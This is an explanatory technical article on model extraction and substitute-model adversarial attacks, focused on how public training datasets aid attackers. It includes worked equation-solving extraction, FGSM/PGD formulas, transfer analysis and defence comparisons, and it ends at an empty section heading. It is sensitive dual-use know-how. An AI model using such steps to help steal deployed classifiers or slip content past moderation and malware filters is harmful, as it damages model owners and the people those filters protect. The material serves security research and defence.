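# Model extraction and substitute-model attacks that use publicly released training datasets

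## What a released dataset gives an attacker

In model extraction, an attacker copies a machine-learning model that somebody else runs by sending it inputs, collecting the outputs and training a second model on the pairs. In a substitute-model attack, the attacker uses such a second model, which they can inspect freely, to find inputs that the original will also get wrong. Both attacks need data. Many developers publish their training datasets so that others can check and build on their work, and this saves attackers much of the effort of gathering their own.

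### The deployed model and its substitute

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a news site might screen readers' comments with a classifier that labels each one "acceptable" or "abusive". Suppose the site's engineers trained it on 100,000 old comments that moderators had labelled by hand, and the site later published those comments for research.

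The filter is the deployed model that the attacker wants to copy or mislead. Papers also call it the target or the victim. The substitute is the model that the attacker trains to behave like the filter. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word "substitute", while other papers call it a surrogate, proxy, clone or knockoff.

Outsiders interact with the filter through queries, which are inputs they send to the deployed model and whose answers they can read. On the news site, the answer is only the top label, since a comment either appears or does not. If the site sold the filter to other publishers as a paid service, it might also return scores, such as 0.83 for "abusive" and 0.17 for "acceptable". Scores show how close an input is to the border between the classes. This can't be seen from the top label, because comments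 that score 0.51 and 0.99 for "abusive" are both labeled "abusive".

An attacker can need far fewer queries when the interface returns scores rather than labels alone. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) shows why for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. The model takes an input of $d$ numbers $x$ and computes the score $1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x+\beta)})$ from $d$ weights $w$ and a constant $\beta$. Each score gives one linear equation in these $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ random queries are very probably enough to recover the whole model. When the interface returned only labels, the paper's attacks on various kinds of model needed up to 100 times as many queries.

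### What a release can contain

The inputs, such as 100,000 real comments, are useful even without labels because an attacker can send them to the model as realistic queries. Researchers call such inputs in-distribution, meaning they are the same kind of data the deployed model was trained on. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) found in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that substitutes trained on a model's answers to random noise did not learn. They thought the likely reason was that noise does not resemble the inputs the model normally handles.

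An attacker who has the labels can train a substitute without contacting the site. Papernot and colleagues thought this impractical for anyone without a large labelled dataset, since the models they considered had learned from tens of thousands of labelled examples. When the dataset is published, the attacker no longer has to collect and label one.

Most releases also include a label taxonomy, which lists the classes with some definition of each and determines which outputs the substitute must have. Annotation rules, the instructions the moderators followed, also settle doubtful cases, such as whether quoting somebody else's insult to complain about it counts as abuse. An attacker can use these rules to learn where the site meant to draw the border between classes and to label new comments the same way, though the filter may have learned a different border.

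Dataset publishers usually split their examples into a training set and a test set, which is held back to evaluate the finished model. An attacker who knows the split can train a substitute on the same comments the site's engineers used and evaluate it on the same test set. The attacker also knows which comments the filter was trained on, which they would have to infer from the filter's behaviour if the data were private.

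Feature code, which turns raw input into numbers, is easy to overlook. Tramèr and colleagues write the deployed model as $f(\mathrm{ex}(M))$, where $M$ is the raw input, $\mathrm{ex}$ is the feature extraction and $f$ is the classifier. An attacker may not know $\mathrm{ex}$. Amazon had only partly documented its own when Tramèr and colleagues studied its service, and they treated recovering such hidden steps as a separate part of the attack. If the comment filter only counts words, it can't distinguish two comments that contain the same words in a different order, and anyone who has read the published code knows this before sending any queries.

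The released dataset may not match the data used to train the current model. The site may have retrained the filter on newer comments or added private ones. Either change would reduce the data overlap, which is the share of training examples that the substitute and deployed models have in common, and the attacker may not be able to tell by how much.

### Four levels of access

How an attacker can use a released dataset depends on whether they can also obtain the deployed model's answers. Most cases in the literature fall into one of four situations.

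1. The dataset with no queries. The attacker trains on the released comments and labels and never contacts the site, so the site has no traffic to inspect. The attacker, for their part, cannot check how closely the substitute matches the filter.
2. The dataset plus queries. The attacker sends released comments to the filter and trains on its answers in place of the moderators' labels. Wherever the filter is wrong, the two differ, and the substitute learns the error with the rest.
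3. A related public dataset plus queries. The site has kept its comments private, but another site has published similar ones. Their labels may follow a different scheme, which matters less here because the filter's answers replace them. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, worked at this level when they used part of a public set of 1.3 million images, without its labels, to query a model whose owner had trained it on 1 billion private labelled images.
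4. A published collection of the model's own outputs. Somebody else has already run the queries and released the inputs together with the answers, as researchers do with logs of chatbot conversations. The attacker cannot choose the inputs, but a limit on queries does not affect them either.

These levels are not ordered from weakest to strongest. At the first level the substitute is trained on the annotators' labels, and at the other three it is trained on the deployed model's outputs. The annotators' labels and the model's labels match wherever the model is right. A filter will usually do well on comments it was trained on, so its top labels for those comments mostly repeat what the attacker has already downloaded. Queries from the test part are more likely to expose the filter's mistakes. Scores give the attacker new information whether the queries come from the training part or the test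 part.

### What the attacker wants

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives for attackers, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a copy that does the task well, as measured by task accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly. One reason to want such a copy, according to Tramèr and colleagues, is to stop paying for each query.

A public dataset changes this first goal more than the others. Anyone with 100,000 labelled comments can train a comment filter, and whether that counts as theft depends on the terms of the release. Querying the deployed model is worthwhile only if it is better than a model the attacker could train on the release alone, for instance because the owner also had private data.

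The second goal is a copy that agrees with the original even in its errors. Agreement, which papers also call fidelity, is the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer, right or wrong. High accuracy in both models does not guarantee high agreement, as the ten comments in this table show. A stands for "acceptable" and B for "abusive".

| Comment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
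|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | A | A | B | A | B | A | A | B | A | B |
| Deployed model | A | A | A | A | B | A | B | B | A | B |
| Substitute | A | A | B | A | A | A | A | B | B | B |
| Same answer? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

Out of ten comments, the deployed model is wrong on 3 and 7, and the substitute is wrong on 5 and 9. Both have 80% task accuracy, but they agree on only six comments. If both had been wrong on 3 and 7, they would have agreed on all ten with the same accuracy.

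For two labels there is a simple rule. If the deployed model errs on a share $e_D$ of inputs, the substitute on a share $e_S$, and both at once on a share $b$, then

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - e_D - e_S + 2b.$$

If both models have a 20% error rate, their agreement can range from 60% to 100%, and it would be 68% if their errors were statistically independent. With three or more labels, the formula gives only an upper limit on agreement, since the two models can give different wrong labels to the same input.

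A substitute that labeled all ten comments correctly would agree with this filter on only eight. Jagielski and colleagues point to this conflict between accuracy and agreement. Unless the deployed model is flawless, a more accurate substitute can agree with it less often. The strictest form of agreement is functional equivalence, where the two models agree on every possible input. Functionally equivalent models can still have different weights. In many networks, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out leaves the outputs unchanged, so an attacker could not tell the two versions apart by querying them.

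Published agreement figures depend on the inputs used to measure them. Tramèr and colleagues, who call agreement "extraction accuracy", measure it both on inputs like the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from everything the model could accept. A substitute might do well on the first and badly on the second.

The third goal is a way to prepare inputs that mislead the deployed model. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. Papernot and colleagues illustrate this with two pictures that people see as the same stop sign, one of which a neural network classifies as a yield sign. Formally, the attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to an input $x$ that makes the model label $x+\delta$ differently from $x$. The usual search methods need the model's weights, which the attacker has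 for the substitute but not for the deployed model.

A substitute model is useful to an attacker because adversarial examples made on one model tend to mislead others, a property called transfer. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured transfer on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. They split 50,000 training images into five separate sets of 10,000, trained one model on each set, and tested the examples made on each model against the others. At least 49% of the examples transferred between neural networks and more than 94% between logistic regressions, although no two models had seen the same training image. The changes to the images were fairly large (0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white), so subtler ones may well transfer less often.

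The third goal, making adversarial examples, is linked to the second, agreement with the deployed model. Jagielski and colleagues argue that closer agreement lets more adversarial examples transfer from the substitute to the deployed model, and that an attacker with this aim should care particularly about agreement on altered inputs. Task accuracy matters less, and the 2016 attack that used synthetic queries was designed to trace the deployed model's borders between classes rather than to maximise the substitute's accuracy. An attacker can also pursue one goal after another. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, note that an extracted model can then be used to make adversarial examples.

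### Origins and the ATLAS classification

Both lines of work took their present form in 2016, in studies of what an attacker could do without the training data. Tramèr and colleagues built on an earlier algorithm by Lowd and Meek for simple two-class models and attacked commercial prediction services. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then extracted copies that matched the originals on every input they tested, using between 650 and 4,013 queries for each. Their attacker knew only what the service disclosed about the training data.

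Earlier studies of transfer gave the attacker a labelled training set from the same source as the deployed model's. Papernot and colleagues wanted to drop that requirement. Their attacker started with a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, generated more artificially, and used the deployed model's answers as labels. When a developer publishes the training set, anyone can meet the earlier requirement. These early results therefore describe an attacker with less data than someone who has downloaded a release, though the extracted models were also small and simple by later standards.

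MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit still revises, lists the same steps and includes case studies. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, and places the gathering of public datasets under Resource Development, where the attacker assembles the means for a later attack. The entry for this step, *Datasets*, covers both data that the victim organisation uses and data that merely resemble them.

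MITRE lists building the substitute under a later tactic, AI Attack Staging, as "Create Proxy AI Model", which has three variants. *Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts* covers training on collected material such as datasets, which matches the case where the attacker has the dataset but makes no queries. *Train Proxy via Replication* covers training on answers the attacker has obtained by repeatedly querying the deployed model. In the third variant, the attacker uses an existing pre-trained model. A published collection of outputs does not fit neatly into either of the first two, because its labels are the deployed model's answers but the attacker downloaded them instead of querying the model.

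MITRE lists querying a model and training on its answers twice. The second entry, "Extract AI Model", has nearly the same wording but falls under the tactic Exfiltration. The staging entry covers preparation for a further attack, such as evasion, while the exfiltration entry covers the theft of intellectual property. MITRE also rates each technique's maturity as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. It rates extraction as Realized, and both dataset gathering and proxy training as Demonstrated.

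That lower grade may partly reflect how little there is to observe. MITRE's *AI Attack Staging* points out that some staging techniques are hard to mitigate because attackers can carry them out offline. An owner who hosts the dataset on their own servers at least learns something about who downloaded it.

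## Training a substitute from the dataset alone

An attacker who has only the labelled dataset can train a substitute, compute adversarial examples on it and submit them to the deployed model without having queried it before.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider training a substitute from the dataset alone the most realistic way to attack a model with adversarial examples. An owner can keep the weights secret to stop attacks that need them, and can limit each user's queries to hamper attacks that probe the model repeatedly. Neither measure affects an attacker who needs only the training data, which usually comes from public sources.

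### Computing the changes

Most research on these attacks uses image classifiers, because an image is a list of numbers and an attacker can change each one slightly. Training lowers a classifier's loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker instead changes the input to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.

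The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(y, x, \hat{w})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, $y$ the correct label, $\hat{w}$ the substitute's weights, $\ell$ the loss and $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel's value rises or falls by the same amount $\varepsilon$. If the gradient for two pixels is $(0.2, -3)$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the first pixel becomes 0.1 brighter and the second 0.1 darker.

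Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(y, x_t, \hat{w})\big)\Big)$$

The attack starts from the original image $x_0$, and $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps of size $\alpha$. If a pixel has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi$ resets it to the nearest permitted value. According to *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), attackers who plan $T$ steps generally set $\alpha$ to $\varepsilon/T$. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can adjust when the direction of steepest increase changes.

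### How much of the effect carries over

Both formulas use the substitute's gradient, but the attacker wants to raise the deployed model's loss. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) worked out how much of the effect carries over to the deployed model. Let $\nabla \ell$ be the deployed model's gradient and $\nabla \hat{\ell}$ the substitute's. A small change $\delta$ raises the deployed model's loss by roughly the dot product $\delta \cdot \nabla \ell$.

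The attacker doesn't know $\nabla \ell$, so they choose the $\delta$ that most increases the substitute's loss. If the total length of $\delta$ may not exceed $e$, the best choice is a step of length $e$ along the substitute's gradient:

$$\delta = e\,\frac{\nabla \hat{\ell}}{\lVert \nabla \hat{\ell} \rVert}$$

Putting this into the dot product gives the gain in the deployed model's loss:

$$\Delta \ell \approx e\,\frac{\nabla \hat{\ell} \cdot \nabla \ell}{\lVert \nabla \hat{\ell} \rVert} = e\,\lVert \nabla \ell \rVert \cos\theta \;\le\; e\,\lVert \nabla \ell \rVert$$

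where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who had the deployed model's own weights would reach the upper limit.

In a two-pixel example, the step length is $e = 0.1$ and the gradient of the deployed model's loss is $(3, 4)$. This gradient has length 5, so the largest possible gain in loss is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.50$. If the substitute's gradient is $(4, 3)$, its dot product with the deployed gradient is $12 + 12 = 24$. Dividing by the substitute gradient's length of 5 and multiplying by 0.1 gives a gain of 0.48, almost the maximum. If the substitute's gradient is $(4, -3)$, the dot product is $12 - 12 = 0$, so a step along it can greatly increase the substitute's loss while leaving the deployed model's loss roughly unchanged.

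FGSM limits the change to each pixel instead of the total length, so it uses only the signs of the substitute's gradient. If that gradient is $(4, 3)$, both pixels go up and the gain is $0.1 \times (3 + 4) = 0.7$, the most that this limit allows. If it is $(4, -3)$, the second pixel goes down and the result is $0.1 \times (3 - 4) = -0.1$, which makes the deployed model slightly more confident in the right answer.

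The formula also contains the length of the deployed model's gradient. A model whose loss is very sensitive to small changes in its input is easier to attack from any substitute. Developers can reduce this sensitivity by penalising large weights during training, a form of regularisation. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the substitute's loss varies when the attacker trains it on a different sample of the same kind of data. If it varies a lot, a weak point found on one substitute may exist only because of the sample used to train it.

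They tested this on handwritten eights and nines, with 5,900 images for the deployed model and a separate 5,900 for the substitute. The better the two models' gradients aligned, the closer the attack came to one computed on the deployed model. Strongly regularised substitutes worked better on average, although their adversarial examples needed larger changes. Substitutes trained on 20% of the attacker's images caused similar error rates.

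Demontis and colleagues repeated the test on about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. The detectors represented each app as a list of features that are either present or absent, so an attacker couldn't change a feature slightly. To keep the apps working, the researchers let the attack add features but not remove them. The main findings held. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, resisted much better than they had in the test on digits, because the attack altered few features and so affected few of the trees.

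The linear approximation is reliable only for small changes or for models whose loss is fairly smooth. The attacker also can't measure the alignment without access to the deployed model, so the formula helps explain transfer, but the attacker can't use it to predict whether an attack will work.

The weights matter to this argument only through the gradients. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out that if two networks are functionally equivalent, any altered input that misleads one will mislead the other, even if their internal representations differ. A change made directly to one network's internal representation, however, typically won't work on the other. An attacker who can only alter inputs therefore loses nothing by using a substitute with different weights, provided it responds to inputs in the same way as the target.

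### Fragile features in the dataset

Demontis and colleagues' formula does not explain why two separately trained models should have similar gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the similarity to the data. Datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, so separate models learn many of the same fragile ones. On the news site, for example, abusive comments might lack a final full stop more often than acceptable ones. A filter could learn this pattern, and adding a full stop would then make an abusive comment look more acceptable to it.

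Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. The fragile features, which the paper calls non-robust, are useful but not robustly useful.

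Ilyas and colleagues relabelled a training set to test whether models learn from such features. They assigned each image a new class and altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier put it in that class. They picked the new class at random in one version and based it on the old class in the other, so that all dogs might become cats. The images looked unchanged to a person, so the new labels looked wrong. The researchers then trained new models on the relabelled images and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

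| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label set by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, a much larger public photo collection. A model whose training images labelled "cat" all looked like other things could still recognise many real cats, which means the tiny changes made to those images carried information about the classes.

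Ilyas and colleagues linked this to transfer by training five network architectures on the version of the dataset in which each image's original class determined its new label. They had made the images with a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from these images. This is a correlation across five architectures, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. If the explanation is right, an attacker who downloads a dataset also gets its fragile patterns, and ordinary training is enough to find them.

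Other researchers soon questioned how much the relabelling experiment showed. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that the altered images also contained faint traces of robust features, which could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy with random labels. This objection is weaker for the other version of the experiment, because any robust features there still indicate the old class and should lower the accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that came from flaws in one classifier, not from the data. These did not transfer, and Ilyas and colleagues, who had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from fragile features, cite them in support of their own account of transfer.

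Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that fragile features lose most of their usefulness when models learn in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of images without labels. They describe these features as shortcuts specific to one kind of training. A substitute trained on the published labels may therefore share fewer weaknesses with a deployed model that learned mostly from unlabelled data, though the study did not measure how well attacks transferred.

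Two papers offer another explanation, based on superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so an attacker can change one by changing others that overlap with it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reinterprets the small changes in the relabelling result as containing overlapping combinations of useful features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that correlations in the input data determine which features overlap, so different models end up with similar overlaps. Its tests on models without superposition produced no successful adversarial example in 1,000 attempts. The superposition explanation differs from the earlier one on what the network is doing wrong, but in both the training data cause the shared weakness.

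### Attacks with twenty images or none

An attacker may not need the whole released dataset. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) assumes an attacker who cannot query the target model or access its training set, and who has at most 20 images from two classes. Ordinary training on so few images failed, as the substitute memorised them and eight ImageNet classifiers still labelled an average of 81.29% of its adversarial examples correctly.

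One approach is to train an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs one from the compressed version. For every image of a class, the auto-encoder had to output the same randomly chosen image of that class, which forced it to learn how the classes differ. Adversarial examples made on the auto-encoder reduced the average accuracy of eight deployed classifiers to 31.26%. Examples made on a ResNet-50 trained on all 1.2 million images used to train those classifiers reduced it only to 36.26%.

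This doesn't mean that 20 images are as good as a full dataset. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of 255 brightness levels. In a test on a commercial face-recognition service, a substitute trained on millions of faces did clearly better once the researchers lowered the limit to 0.08. They also added a second stage, designed to improve transfer, to the iterated attack on their own substitutes, but describe only the plain iterated attack for the ResNet-50. The attacker also has to train a new substitute for each small group of images, whereas one model trained on the full dataset works for all of them.

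Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) went further in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, using neither a dataset nor a substitute. They report an average success rate of 98.13% against ten well-known ImageNet models, so keeping the training set private would not prevent this kind of attack for photographs. Neither study tested text or software, where an attacker may have a greater need for real examples.

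### Different architectures

An attacker who has only the dataset usually has to guess what type of model the owner trained on it. In a 2016 study on MNIST, Papernot and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples made on one type of model mislead a different type. They trained one model of each of five types on all 50,000 training images. Of the adversarial examples made on logistic regression, 91.43% misled a support vector machine and 87.42% misled a decision tree.

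Neural networks were the hardest to mislead. Examples misled them between 0.82% and 38.27% of the time, depending on the source model the examples were made on. This range overstates the differences between source models, because the examples made on decision trees contained much smaller changes than the rest. A vote among all five models gave little protection, since examples made on logistic regression still misled it 44.14% of the time.

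More recent image classifiers show a similar gap between model families. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports an attack that uses several substitutes at once. The attack succeeded in 78% to 79% of attempts against two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, but in only 30% to 34% against two transformers, which relate all parts of the image to one another.

A simple substitute need not be worse than a complex one. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tests attacks on language models that classify network traffic. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, examples made on logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time, compared with 50.1% for XGBoost, a more complex method that combines many decision trees. This fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that simple, stable substitutes transfer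 well. The deployed model and its data seem to have mattered more, since on one of the five datasets no substitute's examples succeeded more than 39.6% of the time.

### Defended models

Whether the owner has defended the model now matters at least as much as its architecture. The most common defence is robust training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks across 181 image classifiers and compared every combination of defended and undefended models. The table gives the average accuracy loss in percentage points, and the defended substitute it uses is the one of middling robustness.

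| Substitute | Deployed model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 71.4 | 33.2 |
| Defended | Undefended | 20.9 | 8.2 |
| Undefended | Defended | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Defended | Defended | 9.0 | 4.2 |

Attacks work best when the substitute and the deployed model are either both defended or both undefended. Earlier benchmarks used only undefended substitutes, which made defended models look safer than they are. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with a defended substitute lowered defended models' accuracy by 17.19 points, compared with 4.61 for the best attack with an undefended one. The defended substitute's degree of robustness made no consistent difference.

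Awad and colleagues agree with Fenaux and colleagues about robustly trained targets but not about ordinary ones. They made adversarial examples on four small architectures, each with and without robust training, and tested them on larger ImageNet models. Robustly trained targets kept 13.16% accuracy when the substitute was also robustly trained and 48.09% when it was not. Ordinary targets kept 26.58% and 32.88%, so robustly trained substitutes produced stronger attacks on them too, which contradicts the second row of the table. Awad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels, four times the limit that Fenaux and colleagues used on ImageNet, and ran a single attack designed to transfer between architectures. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

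The attacker can apply robust training to the released data, so they only need to learn whether the owner did the same. Fenaux and colleagues estimated the value of this information by treating the attacker and owner as players in a game who each choose the best strategy. Disclosing the choice lowered the owner's accuracy by at most 1.04 percentage points, and made no difference in 7 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset. The loss is small because an owner who keeps the choice secret would usually defend the model anyway, and the attacker can assume so.

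### Preprocessing and private data

Many owners resize, smooth or clean up images before classifying them. If the substitute lacks this step, its gradient may point to changes that never reach the deployed classifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes this problem in purifiers, models that try to remove adversarial changes from an image. When the attack depends on pixels that the deployed system smooths or ignores, much of the change cancels out. The paper also warns that common test procedures can overestimate transfer, because a high success rate may come from a favourable choice of substitute. Demontis and colleagues assumed that their attacker knew how the deployed model represents its inputs.

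Attacks built on a substitute can transfer to a deployed model trained on private data, at least when those data resemble the public data. In Demontis and colleagues' digit test, attacks transferred even though the substitutes shared no training examples with the deployed models. Papernot and colleagues found the same with models trained on separate parts of MNIST. But in each case the researchers had split a single collection, so the two models could still learn the same fragile patterns. An owner who adds private data from another source, such as comments in a different language, might teach the deployed model patterns that the public data don't contain. Ilyas and colleagues' account implies that this should weaken transfer, but neither experiment tested it.

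## Using the released data to query the deployed model

An attacker who can query the deployed model can send it the released inputs and train the substitute on its outputs instead of the published labels.

Let $f$ be the deployed model, $g_\theta$ the substitute with weights $\theta$, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the queries. The attacker looks for the weights that minimise the average divergence $D$ between the two models' outputs:

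$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(f(x_i),\, g_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

The attacker usually minimises the cross-entropy, $-\sum_k f_k(x)\ln g_{\theta,k}(x)$, where $k$ runs over the classes. It differs from the divergence only by a term that doesn't depend on the substitute, so minimising either gives the same weights.

Suppose the news site's filter gives a comment a score of 0.83 for "abusive" and the substitute gives it 0.60. The cross-entropy is then 0.58. It would fall to its minimum of 0.46 if the substitute also gave 0.83, and rise to 0.55 if the substitute gave 0.95. An attacker who sees only the label "abusive" has to train the substitute towards a score of 1, so the loss keeps falling as the substitute's score rises, and the attacker never learns that the filter's score was only 0.83.

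The sum covers only the queries, so two substitutes that match the deployed model equally well on all of them can still differ on other inputs.

### Solving for the weights

For the simplest models the attacker can solve equations instead of training. As Tramèr and colleagues showed, $d+1$ suitable score queries determine a logistic regression with $d$ inputs. Take $d = 2$, and suppose the comment filter only counts insults ($x_1$) and exclamation marks ($x_2$). Its score $p$ for "abusive" then satisfies

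$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \beta$$

The attacker sends three comments:

| Insults | Exclamation marks | Score | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.119 | −2 | $\beta = -2$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 | $w_1 + \beta = 1$ |
| 0 | 1 | 0.182 | −1.5 | $w_2 + \beta = -1.5$ |

The solution is $\beta = -2$, $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 0.5$. The attacker can now compute the filter's score for any comment. One insult and two exclamation marks give $3 + 1 - 2 = 2$, which corresponds to a score of 0.881.

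The queries are suitable if the three points do not lie on one line. If none of the comments had an exclamation mark, $w_2$ would not appear in any equation. Released comments work as well as invented ones if they vary enough. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to extract the two-class models they tested, regardless of how much data the owner had used for training.

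With top labels alone, the same three comments would give only the inequalities $\beta < 0$, $w_1 + \beta > 0$ and $w_2 + \beta < 0$. Weights of 10 and 1 with a constant of −5 satisfy them too. The attacker would need many more queries to find where the border lies.

Tramèr and colleagues used the same idea on models with more classes. Each query to these models returns several scores, and so gives several equations. Their copy of a five-class regression with 530 unknowns, trained on census records, agreed with the original on 99.96% of test data after 265 queries and 100% after 530. A small neural network with 2,225 unknowns was harder to copy, because the search for a solution can settle on weights that fit the answers only approximately. Agreement was 98.17% after 1,112 queries and 99.96% after 11,125. These copies were also about as accurate as the originals, since two models' task accuracies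 can't differ by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree.

Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, don't yield equations of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues used the scores to recognise which end point an input had reached, then varied one feature at a time to see when the end point changed. They recovered a credit-rating tree with 26 end points in 1,722 queries, or 1,150 when the service accepted inputs with missing values.

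None of these attacks needs real data, but a released training set can still reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Amazon's service sorted numeric features into bins whose borders depended on the training data. Tramèr and colleagues had to search for each border with queries, but an attacker with the training set could compute the borders from it.

Jagielski and colleagues extended direct recovery to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one unchanged. As the attacker moves an input along a straight line, the network's output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off. The change in slope at that point depends on the neuron's weights, so the attacker can work out the weights' relative sizes by measuring it in each input direction. About 150,000 queries recovered a network with 12,500 weights,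 and the copy agreed with the original on all 10,000 MNIST test images. For a network with 100,000 weights, 1.2 million queries gave 99.98% agreement.

This attack requires the network's raw outputs at very high precision, which few services would have reason to return. It also doesn't work on deeper networks, where the attacker can't easily tell which layer a switching neuron belongs to.

### Growing a query set from a few images

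To copy a deeper network, the attacker has to train a substitute, and so has to decide which inputs to query. Papernot and colleagues start with a few real images and generate the rest in rounds:

1. The attacker queries the deployed model for the label of every image in the current set $S_\rho$.
2. They train the substitute on these labels.
3. They make a new image from each old one by moving every pixel a step $\lambda$ in the direction that raises the substitute's score for the label, then add the new images to the set.

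The formula for the last step is

$$S_{\rho+1} = \big\{x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(J_g[\tilde f(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho\big\} \cup S_\rho$$

Here $\tilde f(x)$ is the deployed model's label for $x$. $J_g$ is the Jacobian of the substitute's scores, with one row of gradients per class, and the square brackets select the row for that label. The step resembles the fast gradient sign method, but the attacker uses it to find informative queries. The substitute's output changes quickly in these directions, so the attacker needs more labels there to trace the boundary between classes.

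Papernot and colleagues trained two substitutes by querying a network that MetaMind, an online service, had trained for them on 50,000 MNIST digits. MetaMind reported an accuracy of 94.97% for its network. The first substitute began with 150 MNIST test images and reached 81.20% accuracy after six rounds. The second began with 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, and reached 67.00%. The set of images doubles in each round, so the researchers count $100 \times 2^6 = 6{,}400$ queries for the second substitute. The same formula gives 9,600 for the first.

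Given the error rates, the more accurate substitute must have agreed with the deployed model between about 76% and 86% of the time, and the other between about 62% and 72%. Both were still good enough for making adversarial examples. With changes of 0.3 per pixel, the deployed model misclassified 84.24% of the examples made on the first substitute and 78.72% of those made on the second.

The researchers saw a similar pattern with a network that recognised 43 kinds of traffic sign. A substitute built from 500 images was 60.12% accurate, while two built from 1,000 were 71.42% accurate. The first substitute's adversarial examples transferred about as often as those from the other two, or more often.

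Because the doubling soon requires many queries, Papernot and colleagues also tried generating new images from only a random sample of $\kappa$ images per round after the first $\sigma$ rounds. This reduces the total from $n \cdot 2^\rho$ queries to $n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$. With 100 starting images, three full rounds and then three rounds of 400 new images, the attacker would make 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

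The method suits an attacker with little data who wants adversarial examples. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that substitutes built this way are much less accurate at the task than other copies. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), such attacks have succeeded only on small datasets. An attacker who has downloaded the full training set has less need to make images.

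### Choosing queries from a public collection

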